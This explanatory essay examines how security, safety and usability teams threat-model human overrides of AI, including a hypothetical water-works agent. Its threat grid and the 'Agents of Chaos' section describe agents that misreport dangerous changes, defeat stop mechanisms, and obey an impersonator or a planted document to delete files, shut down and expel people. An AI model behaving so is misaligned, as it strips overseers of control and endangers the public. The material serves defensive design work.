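# How security, safety and usability teams model threats to human override of AI

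## What a human override is and how three disciplines see it

A human override is any way for a person to stop, pause, veto, correct or take over from an AI system. Trains and chemical plants had overrides long before AI did, and lawmakers have begun to ask for them in AI too. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a stop button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems. An override can break, and people can misuse or defeat it. A threat model is a written account of who or what could defeat a mechanism, how, and with what effect. Security engineers, safety engineers and usability specialists all write threat models, but they start from different ideas of what goes wrong. These differences are visible even in a much simpler machine, an escalator with a red stop button.

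### One button, three worries

Washington's transit authority, WMATA, at first did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that "pranksters will trigger them" and that riders would fall, according to a 1989 Washington Post report cited in legal scholar Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026). The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The fear of pranks had some basis. LA Metro (2008) reported that one of its maintenance staff had watched on security cameras as children shut down every escalator in a station, which staff then had to spend time and money restarting.

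Engineers worry about how a stop affects the people on an escalator. Al-Sharif (2004) explains in *Intelligent Braking Systems for Public Service Escalators* that the brake must stop the escalator soon enough to limit an injury, but gently enough that riders don't fall. Engineers usually adjust an ordinary brake for a full load travelling down, so it stops an almost empty escalator with a jolt. Volunteers who rode through an ordinary stop rated it 2 out of 10, and they gave 10 to a stop made by friction alone, with the brakes off. Al-Sharif estimates that 2.5% of stops lead to a fall. If that is roughly right, it is mildly dangerous for a child to press the stop button for fun.

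In Boston, no passer-by pressed the stop button during a fatal escalator accident. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called 911, roughly eighteen minutes after the fall. Even the caller, who was trying to help, did not press the marked stop button nearby.

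Bystanders do sometimes press stop buttons. WMATA's *Final Report* (2019) records that a rider pressed the button in a fatal 2018 accident in Washington, while the escalator was dragging a fallen wheelchair user upwards. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an entrapment that June in which passers-by stopped the escalator and the trapped person was unhurt. When the Davis escalator trapped a second rider on 31 July, a bystander pressed the button, though Axios (2026) reported that the woman still went to hospital. Perez puts the delay that time at about two minutes. Boston's transit authority had meanwhile run a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign shortened the delay, but the button's location and function don't explain why one rider waited ten times as long as the other.

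These are a security, a safety and a usability worry, and remedies for one can aggravate another. Perez points out that making a button less conspicuous reduces pranks but delays help. Some design choices ease the conflict. The Pennsylvania Code requires stop buttons to be conspicuous and open to the public, and it forbids using the same buttons to start the escalator. A prankster can then only stop it, though that still leaves the one fall in forty.

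### The forms an override can take

An AI system can have several human overrides, unlike an escalator, which has only one for the public to use. These overrides differ in when the person acts and what happens if the person does nothing.

When an action needs prior approval, the system proposes it and waits. If nobody answers, nothing happens, provided the designers made refusal the default. The danger is that people approve too easily. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the machine has in effect already made supplies only "a veneer of human oversight". In every other form of override, the system carries on if the operator is inattentive.

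*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a self-parking car. A driver who sees a group of preschoolers coming can pause the car until they have passed, after which it resumes parking. If she sees that the car is about to roll onto the watered ground around a tree, she can take over and park it herself. She can also correct the car by telling it to keep a greater distance from obstacles during this one manoeuvre, while it continues to park itself. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes like these, not for an emergency stop, which ends the process. "Human override" is a wider term that includes the emergency stop.

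A stop ends the activity, and Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and winding down in a controlled way. The distinction matters most when the process is dangerous to interrupt. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and an abrupt halt can release them.

Withdrawing access leaves the AI running but removes its means of acting. It suits AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as accounts, files and outside services. Perez uses email as an example. A model that "sends" an email only produces a request, and a separate, conventional program that holds the account sends it. Revoking that program's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) stops the email from being sent, whether or not the model cooperates. However, somebody must know every credential the agent can use, and withdrawing access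 cannot recall instructions that have already gone out.

Logs, audits and reviews after an accident are not overrides. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during operation, from oversight, which works at the policy level or after the event. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm always requires some control. For example, an alarm about a dangerous setting can't prevent harm if the person who hears it has no way to change the setting.

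### From the decision to the halt

The stop path is everything between a person's decision to intervene and the system's halt, including the display, button, network, software and permissions. An escalator's stop path is short enough to time. *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* (2021) divides a two-second stop into about 350 milliseconds of electrical delay, 360 of mechanical delay, 890 while the brake builds up force and 400 under full braking.

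The same paper explains how riders can press a working stop button and see the escalator speed up. The button cuts power to the motor, leaving only the brake and friction to hold the steps back. If the brake is badly adjusted and the escalator is full, gravity pulls the load down, at up to 2 metres per second in reported cases, compared with a normal speed of 0.75 or less. Pressing the button again does nothing because the power is already off. When someone later tests the escalator empty, friction stops it and the test shows no fault. Neither a threat model limited to the button nor a test under the wrong load would have revealed the cause of this accident.

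In the first Davis accident, the failure came before the stop path began, because no passing rider decided to press the button. Even a careful analyst will miss that failure if they start at the button and work inwards.

Permissions are easy to leave out of the path because no one can see them. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained for analysis. Where a stop had been possible but absent, informational, economic and societal harms mostly involved a lack of legal or institutional authority to intervene, while physical harms and those involving AI agents mostly involved a lack of technical capacity. The 80% figure probably understates successful stops, because incident databases seldom include systems that someone halted before they did damage. The split between authority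 and capacity is more useful to a threat modeller, although it too rests on the language models' judgement of what could have happened.

### Three disciplines and one owner

A security control protects a system against deliberate acts by people or programs. A safety interlock brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it in one. A usability feature is a part of the interface that designers judge by whether people can and do use it correctly. One button can be all three. Security specialists ask who could abuse it, safety specialists ask how often it will fail, and usability specialists ask whether anyone will press it.

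The three disciplines share a few terms. A demand is an occasion when the override is needed. A missed stop is a demand on which the system keeps running, either because the mechanism failed or because nobody used it. A false stop is a stop that nobody needed or that someone ordered without the right to do so. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed.

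That probability is easy to over-read. Suppose that on a given demand there is a chance *h* that nobody acts in time, and a chance *p* that the mechanism fails when somebody does act. The chance of a missed stop is then

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *p*.

Suppose *h*, the chance that nobody acts, is 0.3, and *p*, the chance that the mechanism fails when someone does act, is 0.01. With these invented values, the chance that the override fails is 0.307. Making the mechanism ten times more reliable lowers that to 0.3007, while halving the chance that nobody acts lowers it to 0.1585. If *h* is tiny and *p* is large, as with a badly adjusted brake, engineers should work on the mechanism instead. A team that measures only *p* can't tell which situation it is in.

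The owner of an override is the team that sets its requirements, approves its design and accepts its remaining risk. Other teams may comment, but the owner decides which questions must be answered before the override goes into service.

### An invented water works

In a hypothetical town water works, an AI agent reads the plant's sensors and sends new settings to the pumps and the chemical dosing equipment. It makes small changes by itself, but for a large change it shows a prompt on the control-room screen and waits for an operator's approval. A stop button in the control room cuts off the agent's commands to the plant. Staff elsewhere can also withdraw the agent's credentials, which helps if the control room is empty or someone has tampered with the button. Operators need the stop button less than once a year.

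Because the button is rarely needed, most operators will never have pressed it in earnest, and a broken connection could go unnoticed for months. False stops may easily outnumber real ones. With one demand every two years and one false stop a month, operators would see 24 false stops for each stop they needed. After a few years of that, someone might disconnect the button.

Stopping the agent also does not settle what the plant should do next, so the harm can continue after the agent is off. If the dosing pumps hold their last setting, and that setting was the problem, the overdose continues. If dosing stops while the main pumps run, untreated water flows into the town. If everything stops, taps eventually run dry. Perez describes a more extreme case, in which an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the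 agent is halted, and capacity takes days to return.

### The grid

We can compare each discipline's findings in a table with causes as rows and results as columns. The results are missed stops, false stops, and stops that are incomplete or themselves cause harm.

The first rows cover random faults, such as a corroded contact, and design errors, which are present from the first day and recur in every copy of the system. In a bypass, someone disables a protective function, usually to get work done and without intending harm. Operators may be tired or misled by a display, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An insider misuses legitimate access, by choice or under pressure. An outsider is an adversary without such access. The last row covers the AI itself. Perez argues that this threat has no counterpart in older machines,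 because a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

Each cell below holds one possible event at the water works.

| Cause | Missed stop | False stop | Incomplete or harmful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | A corroded contact leaves the button dead | A failing relay cuts off a healthy agent | The stop signal reaches one pump controller and not the other |
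| Design error | The button relies on a server that the agent can overload | An automatic trip set too low halts the agent after every heavy rain | The stop freezes dosing at its last, excessive rate |
| Well-meaning bypass | A technician disconnects the button for maintenance and forgets it | Staff remove the button's awkward cover, and a sleeve catches it | Staff give the agent a spare login, which survives when they withdraw the main one |
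| Tired or misled operator | The night operator approves a tenfold dose without reading the prompt | The operator misreads a trend and stops a healthy agent | The operator stops the agent and forgets to take over dosing |
| Insider | A contractor removes the operators' right to stop the agent | An aggrieved employee withdraws the credentials to cause trouble | An employee times a stop for when the tanks are nearly empty |
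| Outsider | An intruder blocks the stop message on the network | An intruder sends a forged stop order | An intruder has copied the credentials and sends commands after the stop |
| The AI itself | The agent describes a dangerous change as routine | The agent obeys a stop order from a stranger | Commands that the agent scheduled earlier still run |

Some cases fit more than one cell of the table. Washington's officials feared a false stop that would also be a harmful one. Their pranksters would also count as insiders, since everybody on an escalator has legitimate access to the button. Perez recounts two real cases that also fit more than one cell. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, which could lead to missed stops, but investigators discovered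 it because it accidentally shut the plant down. In the other case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The outsider caused that false stop, and the agent's readiness to obey made it possible.

An empty cell may mean that a team looked and found nothing plausible, or that the team's method never led anyone to look. A reader can tell which only if the team wrote down why it left the cell empty.

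The claim to test is that the owner's methods determine which cells get filled. If so, three competent teams that each analysed the water works alone would leave different gaps, and handing the override from one team to another would move the gaps without closing them. The claim would be wrong if the three teams produced much the same grid. It would also be weakened if something other than method, such as accidents, explained the gaps. Washington's escalator signs and Boston's escalator campaign each followed a rider's death. In both cities a transit authority ran the escalators before and after, and the accident changed its priorities. Owners may well learn more from accidents than from their methods, but a water works that needs its stop less than once a year will rarely give its owner the chance to learn that way.

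## Analysing the override as a security control

A security team analysing the water-works stop will first diagram who sends what to whom, then ask who might want to interfere. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, did this for human oversight of AI in general in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They argue that oversight gives attackers a new target, because defeating the overseers removes a safeguard that other people rely on. They treat the overseers, the overseers' software and the AI as parts of a single computer application so that they can use a standard software-security method.

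### Drawing the boundaries

The picture is a data-flow diagram in which arrows show data passing between people and programs. Dashed lines mark privilege boundaries, where one party has more rights than the other. Security specialists usually mean rights to read data, change it or run software. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene, so a party with more privilege can stop or correct one with less.

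They arrive at five levels of privilege. At the water works, a public-health panel that writes guidance on dosing would have advisory privilege, which carries no rights inside the system. Laboratory staff who send the agent their test results would have user privilege. The agent itself ranks above them, followed by the control-room operators who oversee it and then the plant manager.

This ranking already determines who may stop the agent. A laboratory technician who sees an alarming chlorine reading can report it to the operators, which the diagram shows with an arrow, but can't stop the agent. The escalator button, by contrast, lets any rider stop the machine. The manager can tell the operators to leave the agent running, and the diagram shows this as an ordinary instruction. A team might want to deny the technician a stop control and give the manager this power, but it should decide both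 deliberately.

The team also has to add the dosing pumps to the diagram. Ditz and colleagues designed their diagram to fit many systems, and it shows an intervention ending at the AI. The pumps would appear, at most, as one more recipient of the AI's output. An analyst who copies the diagram unchanged will count a stop as successful once the agent is no longer producing output, even if the pumps are still maintaining a tenfold dose.

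Next comes a list of what the team must protect. Ditz and colleagues name two physical assets, the overseers' credentials and any personal data they hold, and seven abstract ones. Three of the seven are the classic goals of computer security: confidentiality, integrity (data and functions are correct) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). They take the other four from research on what makes oversight effective:

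- *Epistemic access*: the overseers understand the AI well enough to judge it. An operator whose screen shows a false dose lacks this.
- *Causal power*: they can change what the AI does. An operator with a dead button lacks this.
- *Self-control*: they command their own actions. An operator acting under a threat does not.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want what the oversight is for. An operator who has taken a bribe wants something else.

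These four are the most useful part of the analysis for anyone designing an override. A conventional list of assets to protect would include the button and the network but leave out the person who has to press it.

### Six kinds of attack

Once the team has the diagram and the assets, it works through STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The table applies STRIDE to the water works. Its last column lists the main assets that Ditz and colleagues assign to comparable attacks.

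| Threat | Meaning | At the water works | Main assets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | Someone with a stolen password approves a dose as the night operator | Confidentiality, self-control |
| Tampering | Altering data or functions | Someone alters the sensor readings, and the operator sees no reason to stop | Integrity, epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden without leaving a usable trace | A bribed operator approves a dangerous change and edits the log | Fitting intentions, integrity |
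| Information disclosure | Reading what one shouldn't | An outsider learns from the staff rota when the control room is empty | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Junk traffic keeps staff elsewhere from withdrawing the agent's credentials | Availability, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one wasn't given | The agent's account acquires the right to reconnect itself after a stop | Causal power |

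Self-control appears in the spoofing row because the logs will show the impostor's actions as the operator's own, so the operator no longer controls all the actions recorded under their name.

Coercion and bribery come under repudiation. They fit awkwardly there, since a frightened operator may leave a complete record of their actions, but at least the team has to write these threats down when using the method. The countermeasures include training staff to recognise bribery, a procedure for reporting threats, and secure channels for whistleblowers. More familiar ones are intrusion detection, encryption, traffic filtering, openness about a system's components, and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its weaknesses. Ditz and colleagues call this a minimal list. They also recommend estimating how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do, which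 they didn't attempt for a system that hasn't been built.

The checklist can also cover the AI as an attacker. If an agent's tools give it access to an operator's credentials, it can act as that operator, and the team can list this under spoofing, as it would any other credential theft.

### Who may do what

The remedies for most rows of the table are rules about permission. Many of these rules go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out eight design principles that security engineers still learn.

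One of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles is to deny by default, meaning the system refuses every request unless a rule allows it. They argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out somebody who should get in, which is safe and soon noticed, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed.

This argument works well for the agent's commands to the pumps, but both parts of it fail for an order to stop the agent. Refusing a stop isn't safe, and with one demand every two years, nobody will notice soon that the system refuses stops. Designers therefore endanger the town if they apply the same principle to the operator. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only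 in an emergency. That is a better model for a stop than a locked door, because it has different rules for entering and leaving.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the rights its job requires. The agent needs to send dose settings within a range, but it doesn't need to edit the list of people who can stop it. Restricting its rights this way is probably the easiest protection to add in this analysis, and it also helps when the agent makes an accidental error.

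Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat them. NIST, the US standards institute, lists this as dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Whether it suits an override depends on which action needs the second person. If each of two operators has a 0.3 chance of failing to act in time when a stop is needed, independently of the other, the chance that the stop isn't ordered is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, when both must order it, and 0.3², or 0.09, when either may. Requiring both is safer against malice, however. If each operator has a 1% chance of wanting to do harm, requiring both cuts the risk to one in 10,000, provided they don't conspire, while allowing either to act alone doubles it to about 2%.

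It is therefore sensible to let either operator stop the agent, but to require both to restart it or approve a large change. The figures are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that two people looking at the same misleading screen will judge independently, but neither problem changes which arrangement is better.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials raises a difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975. If an owner revokes somebody's access to a file while that person is using it, letting them finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption. The same choice arises when an agent is halfway through changing the settings of six pumps in a live water system.

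NIST's catalogue also covers emergency shutoff, mainly for data centres and rooms of computer-controlled machinery. The organisation must be able to cut the power, put the switches where people can reach them, and protect them from unauthorised use. In the fourth revision, which Cloudaware's *PE-10 EMERGENCY SHUTOFF* reproduces, the switches had to allow "safe and easy access for personnel". In the fifth, according to myctrl.tools' *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, they need only "facilitate access for authorized personnel". One edit is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, but a shift in emphasis from easy access to authorised access is what one would expect in a security catalogue.

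FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, fills in the details in a way that tends to favour ease of use. It calls for labelled switches near more than one exit, each with a cover to prevent accidental activation, as Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)* shows. The cover doesn't check anybody's identity, and it delays a frightened employee by perhaps a second.

### Breaking the glass

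Strict permissions can lock out someone who should have access in an emergency. Security engineers address this with what NIST calls an audited override. Under conditions the organisation defines, people in certain roles may bypass the access controls, and the system records that they did. Here people override the access control, not an AI. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms* explains that a threat to human life or to a critical mission may leave no time for the normal way of getting access.

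In an emergency, a doctor may need the record of a patient not assigned to them. Hospitals call overriding the access restriction "breaking the glass". According to the American Medical Association's *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary*, the user enters extra authentication and a specific reason, and compliance staff monitor each access. The system therefore relies on reviewing access afterwards instead of refusing it beforehand.

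Reviewing overrides afterwards only works if they are rare, and in Norway they weren't. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient-record system and found that staff used the exception mechanism too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites Norwegian figures in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of all users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. No compliance office can read fifty thousand explanations carefully, and a snooper's explanation would look much like the others.

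*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that the monitoring system of one large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018 for opening records of patients they weren't treating. All were professional medical staff with legitimate accounts, so a threat model limited to outsiders would have covered none of them.

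If anything, operators will use a stop button too little, unlike doctors, who overuse break-the-glass access. Breaking the glass saves a doctor time and opens a useful record, but an operator who stops the agent loses its help and has to run the plant by hand. Stops will be rare enough for a supervisor to review every one.

The hospital data is more directly relevant to approvals. Suppose a water works requires two operators to approve a large change, but lets one approve it alone in an emergency by typing a reason. Because this shortcut saves time on every shift, the water works should expect the Norwegian result. The team should count how often operators use it. If they use it half the time, the two-person rule isn't working in practice.

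### A stranger called Chris

The strongest case for treating an override as a security control comes from an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Perez's case, in which an agent's defence failed and it shut itself down for a stranger, comes from this experiment.

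A researcher kept asking the agent for information about other people, and the agent refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The agent refused again because Discord gives each account a fixed ID number, and the number hadn't changed. Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. There the agent relied on the display name and tone, and it obeyed, even deleting the files that held its memory and configuration.

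Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so testing that ended a day earlier might have recorded the agent as resistant to impostors. The data-flow diagram works better here than trial and error because every new channel appears as another arrow crossing a privilege boundary, and an analyst would ask how the agent knows who is at the other end of each arrow. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed account number into the agent's instructions, but add that this helps only on Discord.

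Another of their cases needed no false identity. A researcher persuaded the same agent to help write rules for the chat server and keep a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added "holidays" with special instructions, and the agent tried to talk other agents into shutting down on one of them. The researcher also used a list of banned members in the document to get the agent to expel people from the server, including members of the research team. Anyone expelled from the only channel the agent listens to can no longer tell it to stop, so a single document gave the researcher a way to cause both false stops and missed ones.

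*Caging the Agents* (2026) attributes such failures to the way language models work. A model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text, with nothing built in to separate instructions from data. On this view the weakness is structural and can't be patched. That may slightly overstate the weakness in practice. In the same experiment, an agent refused more than fourteen variations on fake administrator commands from a researcher, without obeying any. But the designers of a stop can't rely on a refusal rate, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

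At the water works, the stop button should therefore act on the conventional program that passes the agent's commands to the pumps, rather than send the agent a message. That program should do whatever checking the team decides on. Then a stranger can't trigger a stop by persuading the agent, and nobody can prevent one that way.

### Failures without an attacker

Every row of the STRIDE table requires a person or program that acts with a purpose, so the table doesn't cover faults such as a corroded contact. Saltzer and Schroeder classed failing components under "reliability" and left them out of their subject, along with devices that only prevent mistakes, but acknowledged that the line was arbitrary. Half a century later, a security team that follows the checklist will still leave the random-fault row of the grid blank.

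Ditz and colleagues first describe self-control as something that can be impaired by conditions such as fatigue and intoxication. When they turn it into an asset for the threat model, they define it as the ability to decide without malicious outside influence. The threats they then analyse are impostors, coercion and an AI using stolen credentials. Fatigue drops out because the method covers only what an attacker would do, not because anyone argued that it was unimportant.

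A team can identify some of these failures by working backwards from the assets. Availability is one of them, and a corroded contact destroys it as thoroughly as junk traffic. Asking "how could we lose this?" covers the contact and the sleepy operator, unlike asking "who would attack this?" I expect good security analysts already do this, but through their own judgement rather than the checklist.

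The checklist also leaves out time. It distinguishes a login that works from one that somebody has defeated, but has no entry for one that works slowly. If a scarf is caught in an escalator, twenty seconds at a password prompt would matter a great deal. At a water works, twenty seconds of bad dosing is probably tolerable, but a fifteen-minute account lockout after three mistyped passwords may not be. The lockout is a standard defence against password guessing, so here the security analysis has introduced a new failure, and the operator most likely to trigger it is the one hurrying to stop something.

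### The cockpit door

The best-documented case of a security control shutting out its rightful user did not involve AI. It occurred on 24 March 2015 aboard Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, reconstructs the events almost second by second.

The captain left the cockpit at 9:30 UTC. Twenty-nine seconds after the door opened for him, the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, someone outside used the keypad to request entry, and the buzzer sounded in the cockpit. The crew called four times on the interphone. The recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, five violent blows. Air traffic controllers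 called repeatedly and got no answer. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps at 9:41, killing everyone on board.

The cockpit door worked as its designers intended. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. An American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants judged the design's safety risks small compared with the risk of an intruder. They and later rule-makers still planned for emergencies. If both pilots were unconscious, crew outside could enter an emergency code, and the door would unlock for five seconds if no one responded within fifteen. But an attacker might force a flight attendant to give up the code, so a pilot inside could flip a switch that refused entry and disabled the keypad for five minutes, then flip it again.

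Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose. The emergency code allows entry if the pilot has collapsed, and the switch keeps out a hijacker who has the code. Together they let whoever is inside the cockpit decide who enters. The BEA found that neither the original designers nor those who later refined the rules had fully considered a threat from within the cockpit, and its investigators wrote that a door cannot address a risk that could be present on both sides.

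There had been warnings before the Germanwings crash. The BEA lists twelve earlier events since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately endangered an aircraft, may have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected safety. In November 2013, sixteen months before Germanwings, the captain of a Mozambican airliner over Namibia waited until the co-pilot had gone to the toilet and then set the autopilot to descend to the ground. The crash killed thirty-three people, and the recorder, like the one on the Germanwings aircraft, picked up knocking and calls from outside the cockpit.

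Even so, the BEA recommended no change to the door. It considered fingerprint readers for the crew, a key that a departing pilot would carry, and moving the door back so that the toilet lay inside the secure area. It judged that each would weaken security, or add cost with little or no gain, and that attacks from outside remained the greater danger. Instead, it recommended better follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, more protection from financial ruin for those who report themselves unfit, and clearer rules on when doctors may disclose a patient's condition. Doctors had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot two weeks before the flight, and none had told his employer or any authority.

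Another event on the BEA's list supports its caution. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight became incoherent, left the cockpit and tried to get back in with his code. His co-pilot called on the passengers to restrain him, and the aircraft landed safely. A door that always opened to a captain's fingerprint might have let him in. On flight 9525, by contrast, the pilot locked out of the cockpit was the one to trust.

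After the crash, European regulators recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make a suicide harder but not impossible, since some of the earlier crashes had happened with two pilots at the controls. It also warned that bringing an additional person into the cockpit is itself a security risk. A German task force favoured the rule, while the pilots' and flight attendants' unions thought the airlines could abolish it.

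Security as a discipline does consider insiders, so it would be unfair to blame all this on a focus on outsiders. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in their field was an intruder who is otherwise a legitimate user, and Ditz and colleagues list disgruntled employees among the threats to oversight. A complete security analysis of the door would have listed both the pilot inside and the hijacker outside as threats. The analysts would still have had to choose which one the lock should stop, because no setting of that switch stops both. The BEA made that choice openly, after 150 deaths. The choice is defensible, but the investigators gave no estimate of either risk to support it, so a reader who ranked the two differently would find little in the report to argue against.

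The ranking is also specific to aircraft. Hijackers want to get into cockpits, so keeping them out is important. Few people want to get into a water works to stop its AI agent, and the town can manage with manual dosing for a few hours. Staff elsewhere can also withdraw the agent's credentials if the person in the control room has locked the door or is the threat, whereas the captain of flight 9525 had no other way into the cockpit. But if the plant's security team puts remote withdrawal and the button behind the same login server, one locked account can block both.

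## Analysing the override as a safety interlock

A safety engineer would also object to putting the water works' stop button and the remote withdrawal of credentials behind one login server, but the concern would be that the server might simply break. Safety engineers see an override as equipment that protects people from a dangerous process. They ask what state it must bring the process to and how often it will fail to do so.

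Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) guide much of this work. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), covers the work from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. For the water works, seven steps are enough: identify the hazards, define the safe state, specify what the stop must do, set a reliability target, keep the stop independent of normal control, test it periodically, and manage bypasses.

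### Hazards and the safe state

Many teams look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They take each flow in the plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none, or if it came at the wrong time. At the water works, the team can find the danger of a tenfold chlorine dose by asking about "more chlorine", without first imagining a cause such as a broken sensor, a mistaken agent or a bribed operator.

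The safe state is the condition in which the plant does no harm while people work out what went wrong. For an escalator, that usually means standing still. At the water works, holding the last dose, stopping the dosing and stopping everything can each hurt the town. It is better to keep the main pumps running and have the dosing pumps dose in proportion to the flow, at a ratio engineers set in advance. This is safe only for a while, because the water may need a stronger dose after a storm muddies the river, so an operator has to take over within hours.

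The team then writes a testable specification. For example, within five seconds of a press, the program between the agent and the pumps must reject every command from the agent, including any it scheduled earlier. Within thirty seconds, the dosing pumps must be running at the fixed rate. Both conditions must last until an operator resets the stop. These requirements address two entries in the grid, the leftover commands and the frozen overdose. A team that had copied the security diagram, which ends at the AI, would have had no reason to write the second requirement.

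Halting some plants abruptly would be dangerous, so engineers design in advance the sequence of steps that brings them to a safe state. Perez describes the layers that carry out a shutdown. An operator first responds to an alarm. If that isn't enough, a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a controller and shutdown valves, brings the plant down automatically. Relief valves and physical containment deal with any hazard the system doesn't stop. When a US court halts work because of an imminent danger, the law likewise allows the employer to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

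The need to shut a plant down in the right order also affects who may stop it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. The laboratory technician at the water works, who can report a bad reading but can't stop the agent, is in much the same position. Restricting who can order a stop is reasonable on safety grounds, because a stop at the wrong moment could do harm. But if engineers design the stop button to carry out the steps in the right order, most of that justification no longer applies.

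### What an emergency stop must do

Machine builders include the sequence where they need one. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times, override every other function without impairing other protections, and stay in effect until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine.

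ISO also requires designers to let a person decide whether to press the button without having to consider the effects. This requirement is hard to meet at a water works. An operator who wonders whether stopping the agent will cut off the town's water will hesitate, so the engineers have to settle that question before the button goes into service.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, as Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. A machine that still has power could start moving again if its controls failed. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows stops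 that leave the power on for operational reasons, but requires the stopped condition to be monitored and maintained.

These categories carry over fairly well to AI agents, though they weren't written for them, if we treat the agent's access to the plant as the equivalent of a machine's power. A category 0 stop cuts the access immediately, even if the agent has changed only three of the six pumps. In category 1, the program between the agent and the pumps first brings all six to the fixed rate and then cuts the access. In category 2, the agent pauses but keeps its access. That suits a temporary pause, like the one for the preschoolers in front of the self-parking car, but not an emergency, because only the agent's own good behaviour keeps it from resuming. Category 1 is probably right for the water works, provided the stop sequence doesn't need the agent's help.

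### A target and a formula

To set a reliability target for the stop, suppose the town will accept one missed stop in 200 years. With a demand every two years, there will be 100 demands in that time, and the stop may fail on one of them. The target probability of failure on demand is therefore 0.01.

Engineers sort such targets into safety integrity levels. For a function that people rarely need, level 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Level 4 ends at 0.00001, the lowest probability that the IEC draft lets anyone claim for a single system. The water works needs a stop at level 2 or better.

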